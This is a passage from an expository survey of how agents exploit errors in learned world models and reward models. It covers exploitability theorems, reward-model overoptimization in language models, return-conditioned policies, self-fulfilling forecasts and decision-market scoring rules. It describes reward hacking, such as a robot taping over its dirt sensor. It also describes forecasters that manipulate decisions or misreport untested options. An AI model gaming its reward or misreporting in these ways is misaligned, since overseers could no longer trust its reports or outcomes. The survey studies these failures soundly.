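The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward functions in 2022. They call two reward functions hackable if, in the same environment, one ranks π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π. Suppose vacuuming leaves one square metre dirty. The robot's sensor then gives 59 points for vacuuming and 60 for covering the sensor with tape, while the designers would give 59 and 0.

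The paper's main theorem is that any pair of models is exploitable if the set of policies is large enough, unless at least one model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy has the same value in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The set of policies is large enough if it contains at least one policy together with every policy that differs from it only slightly in how likely it is to take each action.

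The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, each model has a direction in which the policy's value rises fastest. If the two models' directions differ anywhere, some small step raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, so the policies at the two ends of that step are a reversed pair. If the directions match everywhere in the region, the same small changes improve the policy in both models. Because the value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this match extends to all policies. The models are then equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

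The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. So it is not limited to absurd policies that no sensible training method would produce.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't establish how large the reversal is or that a planner will find it. It also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. On a narrower set of policies, a wrong model can be harmless. In one example with three states, the model blended the true transition probabilities with 30 per cent pure chance. It still correctly ranked policies that differ only in how often they take one of two actions.

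Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent is limited to a finite list of policies, then for almost any such list there is a reward function that treats some policies as ties but never reverses the true order. "Imperfect World Models are Exploitable" adds a condition missing from their proof and shows that the same conditions don't guarantee a transition model of this kind. Its counterexample is a two-state task in which every possible model ranks the three listed policies in the same order, so exploitation can't happen there either. Whether some other condition would guarantee such a model is an open question.

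### Exploitation as a kind of reward hacking

The paper also proves that any case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. In a reversed pair, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the learned model. The proof uses the true environment with a new reward. For each action in each state, this reward is the number of times π′ takes that action there minus the number of times π does, with later times counting for less. Policy π′ always earns more of the new reward than π, but π still earns more of the original reward, so the two rewards are hackable.

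Suppose the robot has two ten-step plans, one with only slow steps and one with only fast steps, and rewards are not discounted. The invented reward is −10 for each slow step and +10 for each fast one, so the slow plan earns −100 and the fast plan earns +100, even though the slow plan cleans more floor.

The reverse doesn't hold. For example, a machine might have two buttons, with one reward function giving a point for each left press and another giving a point for each right press. The two functions rank "always press left" and "always press right" in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But both rewards depend only on which button the agent presses, not on what happens afterwards. Under either function, each policy therefore has the same value in every transition model, so changing the model can't reverse how the two policies rank.

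The conversion keeps the ranking of the two policies but changes what the agent experiences. A robot that takes the fast route because its model is wrong can learn from the prediction gap. If it instead has an accurate model and the invented reward, it receives exactly the reward it forecast, and the whole error is in the reward gap.

### How far ahead a plan can safely look

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. Two models are ε-exploitable if there is a reversed pair in which each model prefers its favourite by more than ε. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event, over all states and actions. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the models can't be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

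H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The argument assumes a known limit on how much the two models' value estimates for any one policy can differ. For both preferences to exceed ε, the learned model's estimate of the difference in value between the two policies must be off by more than 2ε. Its estimate for at least one of the policies must then be off by more than ε, which is impossible if the limit is ε or less.

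If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which means a γ of about 0.91. If δ is 0.0001, the safe horizon is 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate. Part of that extra accuracy is needed because the largest possible return also rises from 11 to 101. If the designer tolerates reversals up to a fixed share of the largest return, the longer horizon requires a model only ten times as accurate.

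The formula gives the longest horizon that is safe for every pair of models with the same δ, but most pairs do better than the worst case. In the paper's two exploitable examples, with γ at 0.9, the formula allows reversals of up to about 8.8 and 8.5, while the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The formula is also hard to apply to a model learned from camera images, because δ depends on the model's worst error anywhere. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε.

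### Robots that practise in generated video

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so researchers have begun to train robots inside learned models. They often use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first train it on recorded demonstrations, then by trial and error in a world model that generates video of what the camera would show. A reward model estimates whether the video shows success.

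In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a case in which a world model generates video of a robot grasping an object, but the same attempt fails on the real robot. Training on that video would reinforce a movement that doesn't work. They call such mismatches hallucinations and give two reasons why the mismatches grow. The world model generates each stretch of video from its own earlier frames, so small errors lead to larger ones. And as training changes the policy, the robot's movements become less like those in the world model's training data.

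WoVR addresses the first problem by starting some imagined runs from recorded moments near the critical part of a task, especially where the current policy has been failing, so that the model has less video to generate before that part. The researchers address the second by pausing training, collecting new runs with the improved policy and retraining the world model on them. Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed alternating between real experience and imagined training for harder tasks.

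Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, starting from policies trained on one demonstration per task. Average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in generated video, reached 50.9 per cent with the same number of runs outside the world model. On the longest tasks, WMPO stayed at the starting 13.8 per cent, while WoVR reached 35.8. On three tasks with a real Franka robot arm, average success rose from 51.1 per cent to 80 with WoVR and 64.5 with WMPO. WMPO used a different video generator, so these comparisons don't show how much of the difference came from limiting hallucinations.

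*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the imagined runs unchanged but reduces the reward for unreliable ones. It trains a separate network to give each short stretch of generated video a hallucination score H from 0 to 1. The reward R then becomes (1 − αH)R, where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, a success in a video with H = 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1. An α of 0.3 worked best on two groups of LIBERO tasks, and an α of 1 worked best on the third. If the penalty is too strong, it also discards experience that is useful despite flaws in the picture.

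HaWMPO raised average success on these LIBERO tasks from 48.7 to 63.7 per cent. A version of WoVR that trained its world model only once reached 60.9. On a real G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The hallucination score is a learned estimate, so a policy trained against it might find inaccurate videos that get a low score.

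In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier WoVR to longer tasks. They split a task into stages, begin each imagined run at the start of a stage, and reward the agent only for completing that stage. On a real robot, success at packaging a phone, which has four stages, rose from 30 to 75 per cent. They also found that jerky random movements during practice made the generated video worse, so they made the robot's exploration smoother. The randomness that helped in the Doom experiment was in the model's predictions rather than the agent's actions.

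Planners don't always visibly exploit their model's errors. The planner in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) adjusts its actions in whatever direction raises the predicted return, which seems like a good way to find those errors. Yet predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on the one task where the researchers compared them, a simulation of swinging up a two-link pendulum. They suggest that the planner's short horizon helped, and that replanning at every step meant it could correct mistakes. The planner also searches very little. It takes five candidate plans from a trained policy, adjusts each once and looks 15 steps ahead, which comes to 75 uses of the world model per decision, while an older planner in the same study used 120,000. The researchers note that models for other tasks may be less accurate.

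### Reward models trained on human ratings

The definition of exploitation assumes that the agent knows the reward and is wrong only about what its actions lead to, but often the agent learns the reward too. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the total error in the return, with separate terms for the dynamics model and the reward model. The reward model's term is its largest single-step error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a reward model that is wrong by up to 0.01 per step can add up to 1 to the error in the return.

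They also show that random errors in the reward only make training noisier if they average zero and are drawn afresh each time, and more runs reduce that noise. A systematic error can push training in the wrong direction however many runs there are. A trained reward model's errors are systematic in this sense, because it gives the same answer the same wrong score every time.

Language models are the most familiar case. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers can use its scores for best-of-n selection, where the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The score is then a forecast of how a person would rate the answer, so an overrated answer has a prediction gap. Developers can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The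 same mistake is then a reward gap.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as selection or training against a learned reward model goes further. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and checked the gold scores. Both scores rose at first, but after a point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call overoptimization.

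They measured how far the answers had moved from the original language model's by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

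reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers, and using more answers would lower it. The researchers chose the first formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy models were hardly better than chance.

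Random error alone can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. The expected gold score is then the proxy score shrunk towards the average, as in Smith and Winkler's adjustment, so it rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or something besides noise is involved. A systematic error could explain the fall. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, stronger selection would favour answers that are long and bad.

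Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with another language model's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

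### More comparisons and more search

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the improvement in the gold score grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The derivation treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A small K limits the improvement because the new policy can't favour good answers by much. A small M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contains no information about the rest. The best of 2M random draws improves only with the square root of log M, for the same reason that the highest of many noisy forecasts rises slowly.

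They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score at any n closely followed the square root of log M, which increases by only 40 per cent over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The gold scores again came from a model, and the researchers list tests with human preferences as future work.

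Developers can use the rule to decide how far to search. K should grow with log M, and for best-of-n K is close to log n − 1, so developers with ten times as many comparisons can justify choosing from roughly ten times as many answers. Searching further risks overoptimization and adds nothing the data can support.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n is open to reward hacking when n is large. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average true reward may be the wrong standard, because reward models learn from comparisons. They instead use the win rate, which is based on comparing answers in pairs. Best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by that standard, but they present a variant that provably isn't.

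### Staying close to a trusted policy

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty for straying from a trusted policy, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. Training then maximises

average proxy score − λ × KL divergence from the trusted policy

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each answer by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the trusted policy gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 2 points apart. With λ at 1, the new policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time. With λ at 4, it does so 62 per cent of the time.

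The penalty works the same way whether the 2 points reflect better quality or a mistake, so it limits real improvement as well as gains from the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, adding the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

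KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized against the reward model. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Even a small change in the policy can do damage if it favors answers that the reward model greatly overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* cites earlier work showing that hacking can persist when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the trusted policy gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 100,000 points. Giving that answer once in 10,000 times instead would raise the average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of less than 0.001.

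### Comparing several models

Another safeguard is to train several models, called an ensemble, and trust a high forecast only if they agree. The agent can use the lowest forecast, or take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement. If three world models forecast 60, 30 and 20 square metres for the robot's fast route, the robot uses the lowest, 20, and vacuums room by room instead.

This helps only if the models make different mistakes, as with the two sets of forecasts in double Q-learning. If all three learned from runs on bare boards, they might forecast 61, 60 and 59 for the carpet. The lowest forecast would still be 34 points too high, and the agreement would make it look reliable. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can also share mistakes. Aouad and colleagues count ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization, but a paper they cite, by Eisenstein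 and colleagues, is subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Spieler and Behnke tested a penalty for disagreement among several value functions. On a difficult task in which a simulated dog runs, higher disagreement was strongly associated with lower return, with a rank correlation between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on the planner. Disagreement was less strongly correlated with the error in the value estimates, between 0.46 and 0.68. Removing the penalty from their own planner lowered the score slightly on three of four tasks, but on the fourth, pressing a button, success rose from 67 to 100 per cent. Adding the penalty to another planner, TD-MPC2, worsened performance in all three groups of tasks.

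## Forecasts that depend on the choice they guide

The agents described so far start from an action and forecast its reward. Some agents instead start from a high reward, look up which action usually came with it, and take that action. In other cases, a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, or determines which option is tried and therefore which forecasts can be checked. Unlimited data doesn't solve any of these problems.

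### Copying the lucky runs

Suppose the cleaning robot moves to a flat of 100 square metres and can take one of two routes. On the slow route, it always cleans 60 square metres. The other route leads through a door that is open one day in ten. If the door is open, the robot cleans all 100 square metres. If the door is shut, the robot waits in the hall and cleans nothing. The robot can't see the door before it sets off, so it cleans 10 square metres on average by this route.

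The robot has a log of 2,000 runs in which it picked its route by coin toss. About 1,000 runs used the slow route, and each returned 60. Of the 1,000 or so that used the door, about 100 returned 100 and the rest returned nothing. The designers want the best possible result, so they have the robot find the runs that returned 100 and copy them. All of those runs used the door, so the robot now takes the door every day. It aims for 100 but averages 10.

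Given a return of 100, the probability that the robot used the door is 1, but the expected return from using the door is only 10. By keeping only the runs that returned 100, the robot discards the 900 failures that are evidence of the door's risk. Even if the log were a thousand times as long, the robot would have used the door in every run it kept.

Return-conditioned policies choose actions in this way. Engineers train a neural network, such as the Decision Transformer, to predict the next action in recorded runs from the current state and the return the run went on to achieve. They then enter the return they want, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which one action always pays 1 and another, a gamble, pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Of the recorded runs that returned 1, a third used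 the gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles one time in three and averages −0.17.

Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, such an agent can reliably reach a target only if selecting the runs that reached it leaves the odds of chance events unchanged. A target of 100 fails this condition, unlike a target of 60, because the door is open in 10 per cent of all door runs but in every run that returned 100. Earlier tests had mostly used Atari games and simulated walking robots, where the same actions nearly always have the same result. Replaying a successful run works in those settings, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

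Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups and labels each run with its group's average return instead of its own. One network assigns the groups, and another uses them to predict what the environment will do next. Training penalises the first network whenever its groups help the second, so the groups come to reflect the agent's actions rather than chance events. In the robot's log, every door run would get the label 10 and every slow run the label 60, so nobody could ask for 100.

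On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Conditioning on raw returns scored 0.80 and 0.57. CQL, which learns a value function, scored 0.61 and 0.70.

A similar optimism can arise in control as inference, which treats planning as a probability problem. The designer defines an event called success, which becomes exponentially more likely as reward rises, and the agent infers which actions are probable given success. If the robot counts reward in units of ten square metres, the slow route gets a weight of e⁶, or about 403. The door route gets 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰, or about 2,204. The robot therefore takes the door route 85 per cent of the time, as if it were worth 77 square metres. Assuming success makes the door seem likely to be open. The standard correction keeps the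 odds of chance events fixed while the agent infers its actions. The door route's weight then depends on its average return and falls to e¹, or about 2.7, so the robot takes the slow route more than 99 per cent of the time.

A run can also have a high recorded return because the signal was wrong. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that users can condition a predictive model only on what its cameras or other sources would show, not on the underlying facts. If the designers ask for runs in which the dirt sensor detected no dirt, they will also get the runs in which tape covered the sensor.

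### Learning from someone who could see the door

The coin toss in the robot's log chose the route regardless of whether the door was open. Suppose instead that a person who could see the door chose the routes, and took the door route only when the door was open. Every door run in the log would then return 100. Averaging over groups of runs, as ESPER does, would not help, because the log contains no failures to lower the average. A robot that forecasts from this log and can't see the door will predict 100 even when the door is closed and the route returns 10.

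*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error a self-delusion. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model correctly predicts that the prize is in whichever box the expert reaches for. When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. It then treats its pick as if the expert had made it, and whichever box it picked, it predicts a win with certainty when the true chance is one half.

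The mistake lies in which probabilities the model uses for the hidden arrangement, θ. If a is the action and o the outcome, the two calculations are

conditioning: P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

intervening: P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

where both sums run over the possible arrangements. The "do" means that the agent chose the action without knowing θ, so the choice carries no information about it. For the robot's log, conditioning gives the door route 1 × 100 = 100, while intervening gives 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. An agent can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the mere fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined restaurant chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it, because it takes its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

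To apply the correction, the agent has to know what causes what. If opening a box moved the prize into it, the model would be correct to predict the prize every time. The problem also disappears if the agent can see everything the expert saw. Conventional reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating actions as inputs that the agent sets, not as events to predict. Return-conditioned policies bring it back because picking a target return is itself an action, and the designers' decision to ask for 100 doesn't cause the door to open.

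### Actions as news and actions as causes

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should ever choose an action because of what the action is evidence for. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value given that the agent takes it, that is, the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. The standard objection to the evidential view is that it seems to recommend managing the news, which means choosing an action because it is a sign of a good outcome, even if it doesn't help cause that outcome. For example, people who skip the doctor are healthier on average than people who go, but skipping the doctor doesn't make anyone healthier.

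An evidential theorist can answer that patients already know their symptoms, so their decision to stay at home tells them nothing new. The same answer works for the robot. If it knows that a person who could see the door chose the routes in the log, and that it cannot see the door itself, its own choice is no evidence that the door is open. The door route is then worth 10 under both theories. The delusion comes from treating someone else's choices as the agent's own, which neither theory recommends.

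The theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a reliable predictor put the million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents who take the closed box alone average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box.

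Causal theorists reply that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever is in the closed one. They accept that agents who take only the closed box usually leave richer, but say that the predictor offered those agents a better deal and that each still left $1,000 behind. The evidential answer about symptoms doesn't settle this case, because here the correlation does concern the agent's own choice.

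### Predictions that come true because someone made them

In Newcomb's problem, a prediction about the agent affects what the agent can get. A published forecast can also change the thing it predicts. If economists forecast that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

Suppose the robot announces each morning how much floor it will clean. If it announces 50 square metres or more, the residents pick their toys up off the floor, and the robot cleans 60. If it announces less, they leave the toys there, and it cleans 20. Forecasts of 60 and 20 both come true, so the prediction gap is zero in both cases. If f(x) is the outcome when the forecast is x, both values are fixed points, meaning that f(x) = x. The forecast of 60 isn't inflated, because the floor does get cleaner. But a forecaster that chooses forecasts only for accuracy has no reason to choose 60 over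 20, and if cluttered floors gave more regular results, it would choose 20.

Sometimes no forecast comes true, because the forecast changes the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the forecast is 90 per cent, these patients get the care and only 20 per cent die. If training then lowers the forecast to 20 per cent, they lose the care and 90 per cent die. Ordinary training would therefore move the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that took its own influence into account would settle on exactly 70 per cent, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care. This would give it the best available score, an average squared error of 0.13 compared with 0.42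 for a forecast of 71 per cent, but 90 per cent of the patients would die instead of 20 per cent.

Whether a real predictor would use its influence this way depends on how it learns. *Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, imagines a powerful system trained to predict the view from a camera in an AI laboratory whose staff read its predictions. An accurate prediction has to be a fixed point, meaning that it still comes true after the staff have read it and reacted, and there may be many such predictions. In one example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice and checks what the system expects her to do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him, but if it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The essay argues that the system would pick whichever future was easiest to predict, so a program trained only to predict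 would end up steering events. If the predictor were part of a larger agent, it could steer that agent towards predictable outcomes even when they brought less reward.

The essay's author later concluded that the argument was wrong. Suppose the system predicts future A 70 per cent of the time and future B 30 per cent, and each prediction comes true. Training then compares a 70/30 forecast with 70/30 outcomes and leaves the proportions alone. If B is easier to predict in detail, training gradually improves the system's account of A, but it doesn't make B more common. After each example, ordinary training makes whatever happened more probable. It never calculates how a different forecast would have changed what happened, so it can't search for a convenient fixed point. The author expects the mixture of futures to depend on which fixed points are simplest for the learning method.

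Abram Demski, who works on the theory of such agents, wrote a story whose characters have the same disagreement about a fictional machine called Predict-O-Matic. An intern points out that several predictions could fulfil themselves, so the machine must somehow choose between them. A mathematician answers that training might never settle on one and could cycle instead, as the hospital's forecast does. Demski has said that he doesn't firmly endorse any of his characters' views.

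A self-fulfilling pattern can also develop without any search. If someone regularly asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow its answer, their behaviour becomes more regular. The machine learns these regularities, its answers become easier to follow, and an unplanned routine forms.

Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence despite the objection about local training. The model might search for the prediction with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep only the models that score best, which rewards influence however it arose. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once its predictions start to matter. Or developers might use a training method that doesn't work by small corrections. Hubinger and colleagues, who hope to use predictive models safely, assume a predictor that makes each output as accurate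 as possible and never shapes an early output to make later ones easier. They treat how likely we are to get such a predictor as a separate question.

### Advice about options nobody tries

The hospital could avoid the problem by asking for two risk forecasts, one for giving extra care and one for not giving it, and choosing the option with the lower risk. Announcing a forecast would then no longer change whether it is correct. But the hospital sees only the outcome of the option it chooses, so nothing corrects the forecast for the other option, as with the offline robot that had no record of mopping. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy also now has a reason to get that forecast wrong.

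Forecasters are usually scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives them the highest score on average if they report exactly what they believe. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on this problem, in which option 1 succeeds 50 per cent of the time and option 2 succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes option 1 and the forecaster's average score is −0.69. If the forecaster instead gives option 1 a 20 per cent chance, the decision maker takes option 2 and never discovers the lie about option 1. The forecaster's honest 25 per cent for option 2 then scores −0.56 on average, which is higher because that option's outcome is easier to predict.

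The forecast for the option taken is accurate, so the prediction gap is zero on average, and a decision maker who checks this adviser's record would find nothing wrong. The only harm is the regret from taking the worse option.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when there is one forecaster and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be used without knowing which ones the decision maker wants. In the hospital, the forecaster does best by honestly reporting a 90 per cent risk without extra care and claiming an even higher risk with it.

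Using more experts doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. In the decision markets that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option, and each earns the amount by which their revision improves the forecast's score. After the decision, the market cancels all payments for the options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show how this can fail in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. Suppose a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that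 wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, but the company has made what the expert believes is the worse investment.

### Taking every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being taken. Suppose the company would never choose wind after a certain set of forecasts. Two experts who disagree only about wind would then expect the same payment for any given report. The same report would be best for both, so it can't be honest for both.

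If every option does have a chance, the company can divide the score by the probability of the option it took:

payment = score for the option taken / probability of taking that option

If the company chooses solar 95 per cent of the time and wind 5 per cent of the time, it multiplies the wind score by 20 whenever it chooses wind. On average, the wind forecast then counts as much as it would if the company always chose wind. An expert who changes the odds changes both how often each score counts and how much it counts for, but these effects cancel, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision.

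To keep forecasters honest this way, the company must sometimes take an option it believes is worse, perhaps the worst of all. A hospital could hardly withhold treatment at random for this purpose. The company can limit the harm by making bad options very rare, but for an option taken with a probability of one in 10,000, it would have to multiply the score by 10,000, and payments would swing wildly. Hudson notes that in machine learning, smaller probabilities require more training data. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses scoring rules of this type in simulations where the information needed for a decision is spread among several learning agents.

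The decision maker could instead ask one expert for a recommendation and pay them a share of the resulting benefit. The expert then also wants the best option, and no randomness is needed. But somebody has to measure the benefit, and Hudson objects that people often can't write down what they value, and that an outcome might change the decision maker's preferences or ability to report them. An expert paid according to a measured benefit gains from anything that raises the measurement, so this arrangement can replace an honesty problem with a reward gap.

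### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's own solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. An easily predicted option raises every forecaster's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the decision maker towards it.

In one version, the decision maker takes the option with the most favourable forecast from any forecaster. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose forecaster A gives option 1 a 20 per cent chance of success and B honestly gives it 50 per cent, which leads the decision maker to take it. A's average score is −0.92 and B's is −0.69, so A loses 0.22 and B gains 0.22. If A instead inflates option 2's chance to 90 per cent, the decision maker takes option 2. A then scores −1.75 and B, who honestly said 25 per cent, scores −0.56, so A loses 1.19. If both forecasters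 had understated option 1's chance, either could have profited by reporting it truthfully.

Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing its report alone, and that the decision maker takes the best option in every equilibrium. He also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves this must have the same zero-sum form, so developers are unlikely to choose one by accident. The forecasters may still be wrong about options the decision maker doesn't take, although a rival can gain by exploiting a large enough error. A stricter version requires the decision maker to take an option on which the forecasters disagree, if any exists. Honest reporting is then best for every option, but small random errors would lead to more or less arbitrary decisions.

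The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two models trained on the same data may share a mistake, as in double Q-learning, and then neither gains anything by correcting it.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that deliberately let the models learn from their effect on the decision. A single model trained this way became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson further trained models that had learned to manipulate the decision, scoring two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other. This reduced the manipulation faster than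 removing the incentive for it.

### Testing the promises

An agent that makes its own forecasts has to decide which of them to test. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose two conditions for an agent that faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. The first is that it must not overestimate in the long run. If e is its forecast in a round and r the reward it receives, then

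(1/T) Σ (e − r)

summed over the first T rounds, must have a limit of zero or less, or at least never stay above zero by any fixed amount. In other words, the average prediction gap must not remain positive.

An agent that always forecasts 0 meets that condition however badly it acts. The second condition therefore concerns hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended action with a predicted reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent itself forecasts, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

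Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose one hypothesis recommends the door route and promises 1, for 100 square metres. It pays 1 each time it wins and collects 0.1 on average, so it soon runs out of money. A hypothesis that recommends the slow route and promises 0.6 gets back exactly what it pays. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so the robot still tries the door route, but less and less often. In the long run, the robot's forecast can't stay below 0.6 and its rewards have to match its forecast, so it takes the slow route almost every time.

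The same agent can handle payoffs that depend on its own choice. In one of the paper's examples, option 1 pays 0.5, and option 2 would pay 1 if the agent chose option 1 but pays 0 if the agent chooses option 2. An agent that could calculate everything in advance would contradict itself. If it knew it would choose option 1, option 2 would be worth more, so it would choose option 2, which would then be worth nothing. The learning agent settles on option 1 because it gets 0 every time it tests option 2.

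In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take only the closed box, as evidential decision theory recommends, because a hypothesis that forecasts $1,001,000 for taking both goes broke when tested. A causal decision theorist could object that the tests show what agents receive when the predictor expects them to take both boxes, not what this agent would have gained by taking both when the million was there. By design, the theory defines rewards only for the options the agent takes, so it doesn't address that question.

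Both conditions apply only to the long run, so the agent may first overestimate badly for a long time. They also compare forecasts only with the reward received, so a hypothesis that recommends covering the dirt sensor and forecasts the full reward would be accurate in every test.

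## Forecasts raised from outside the agent

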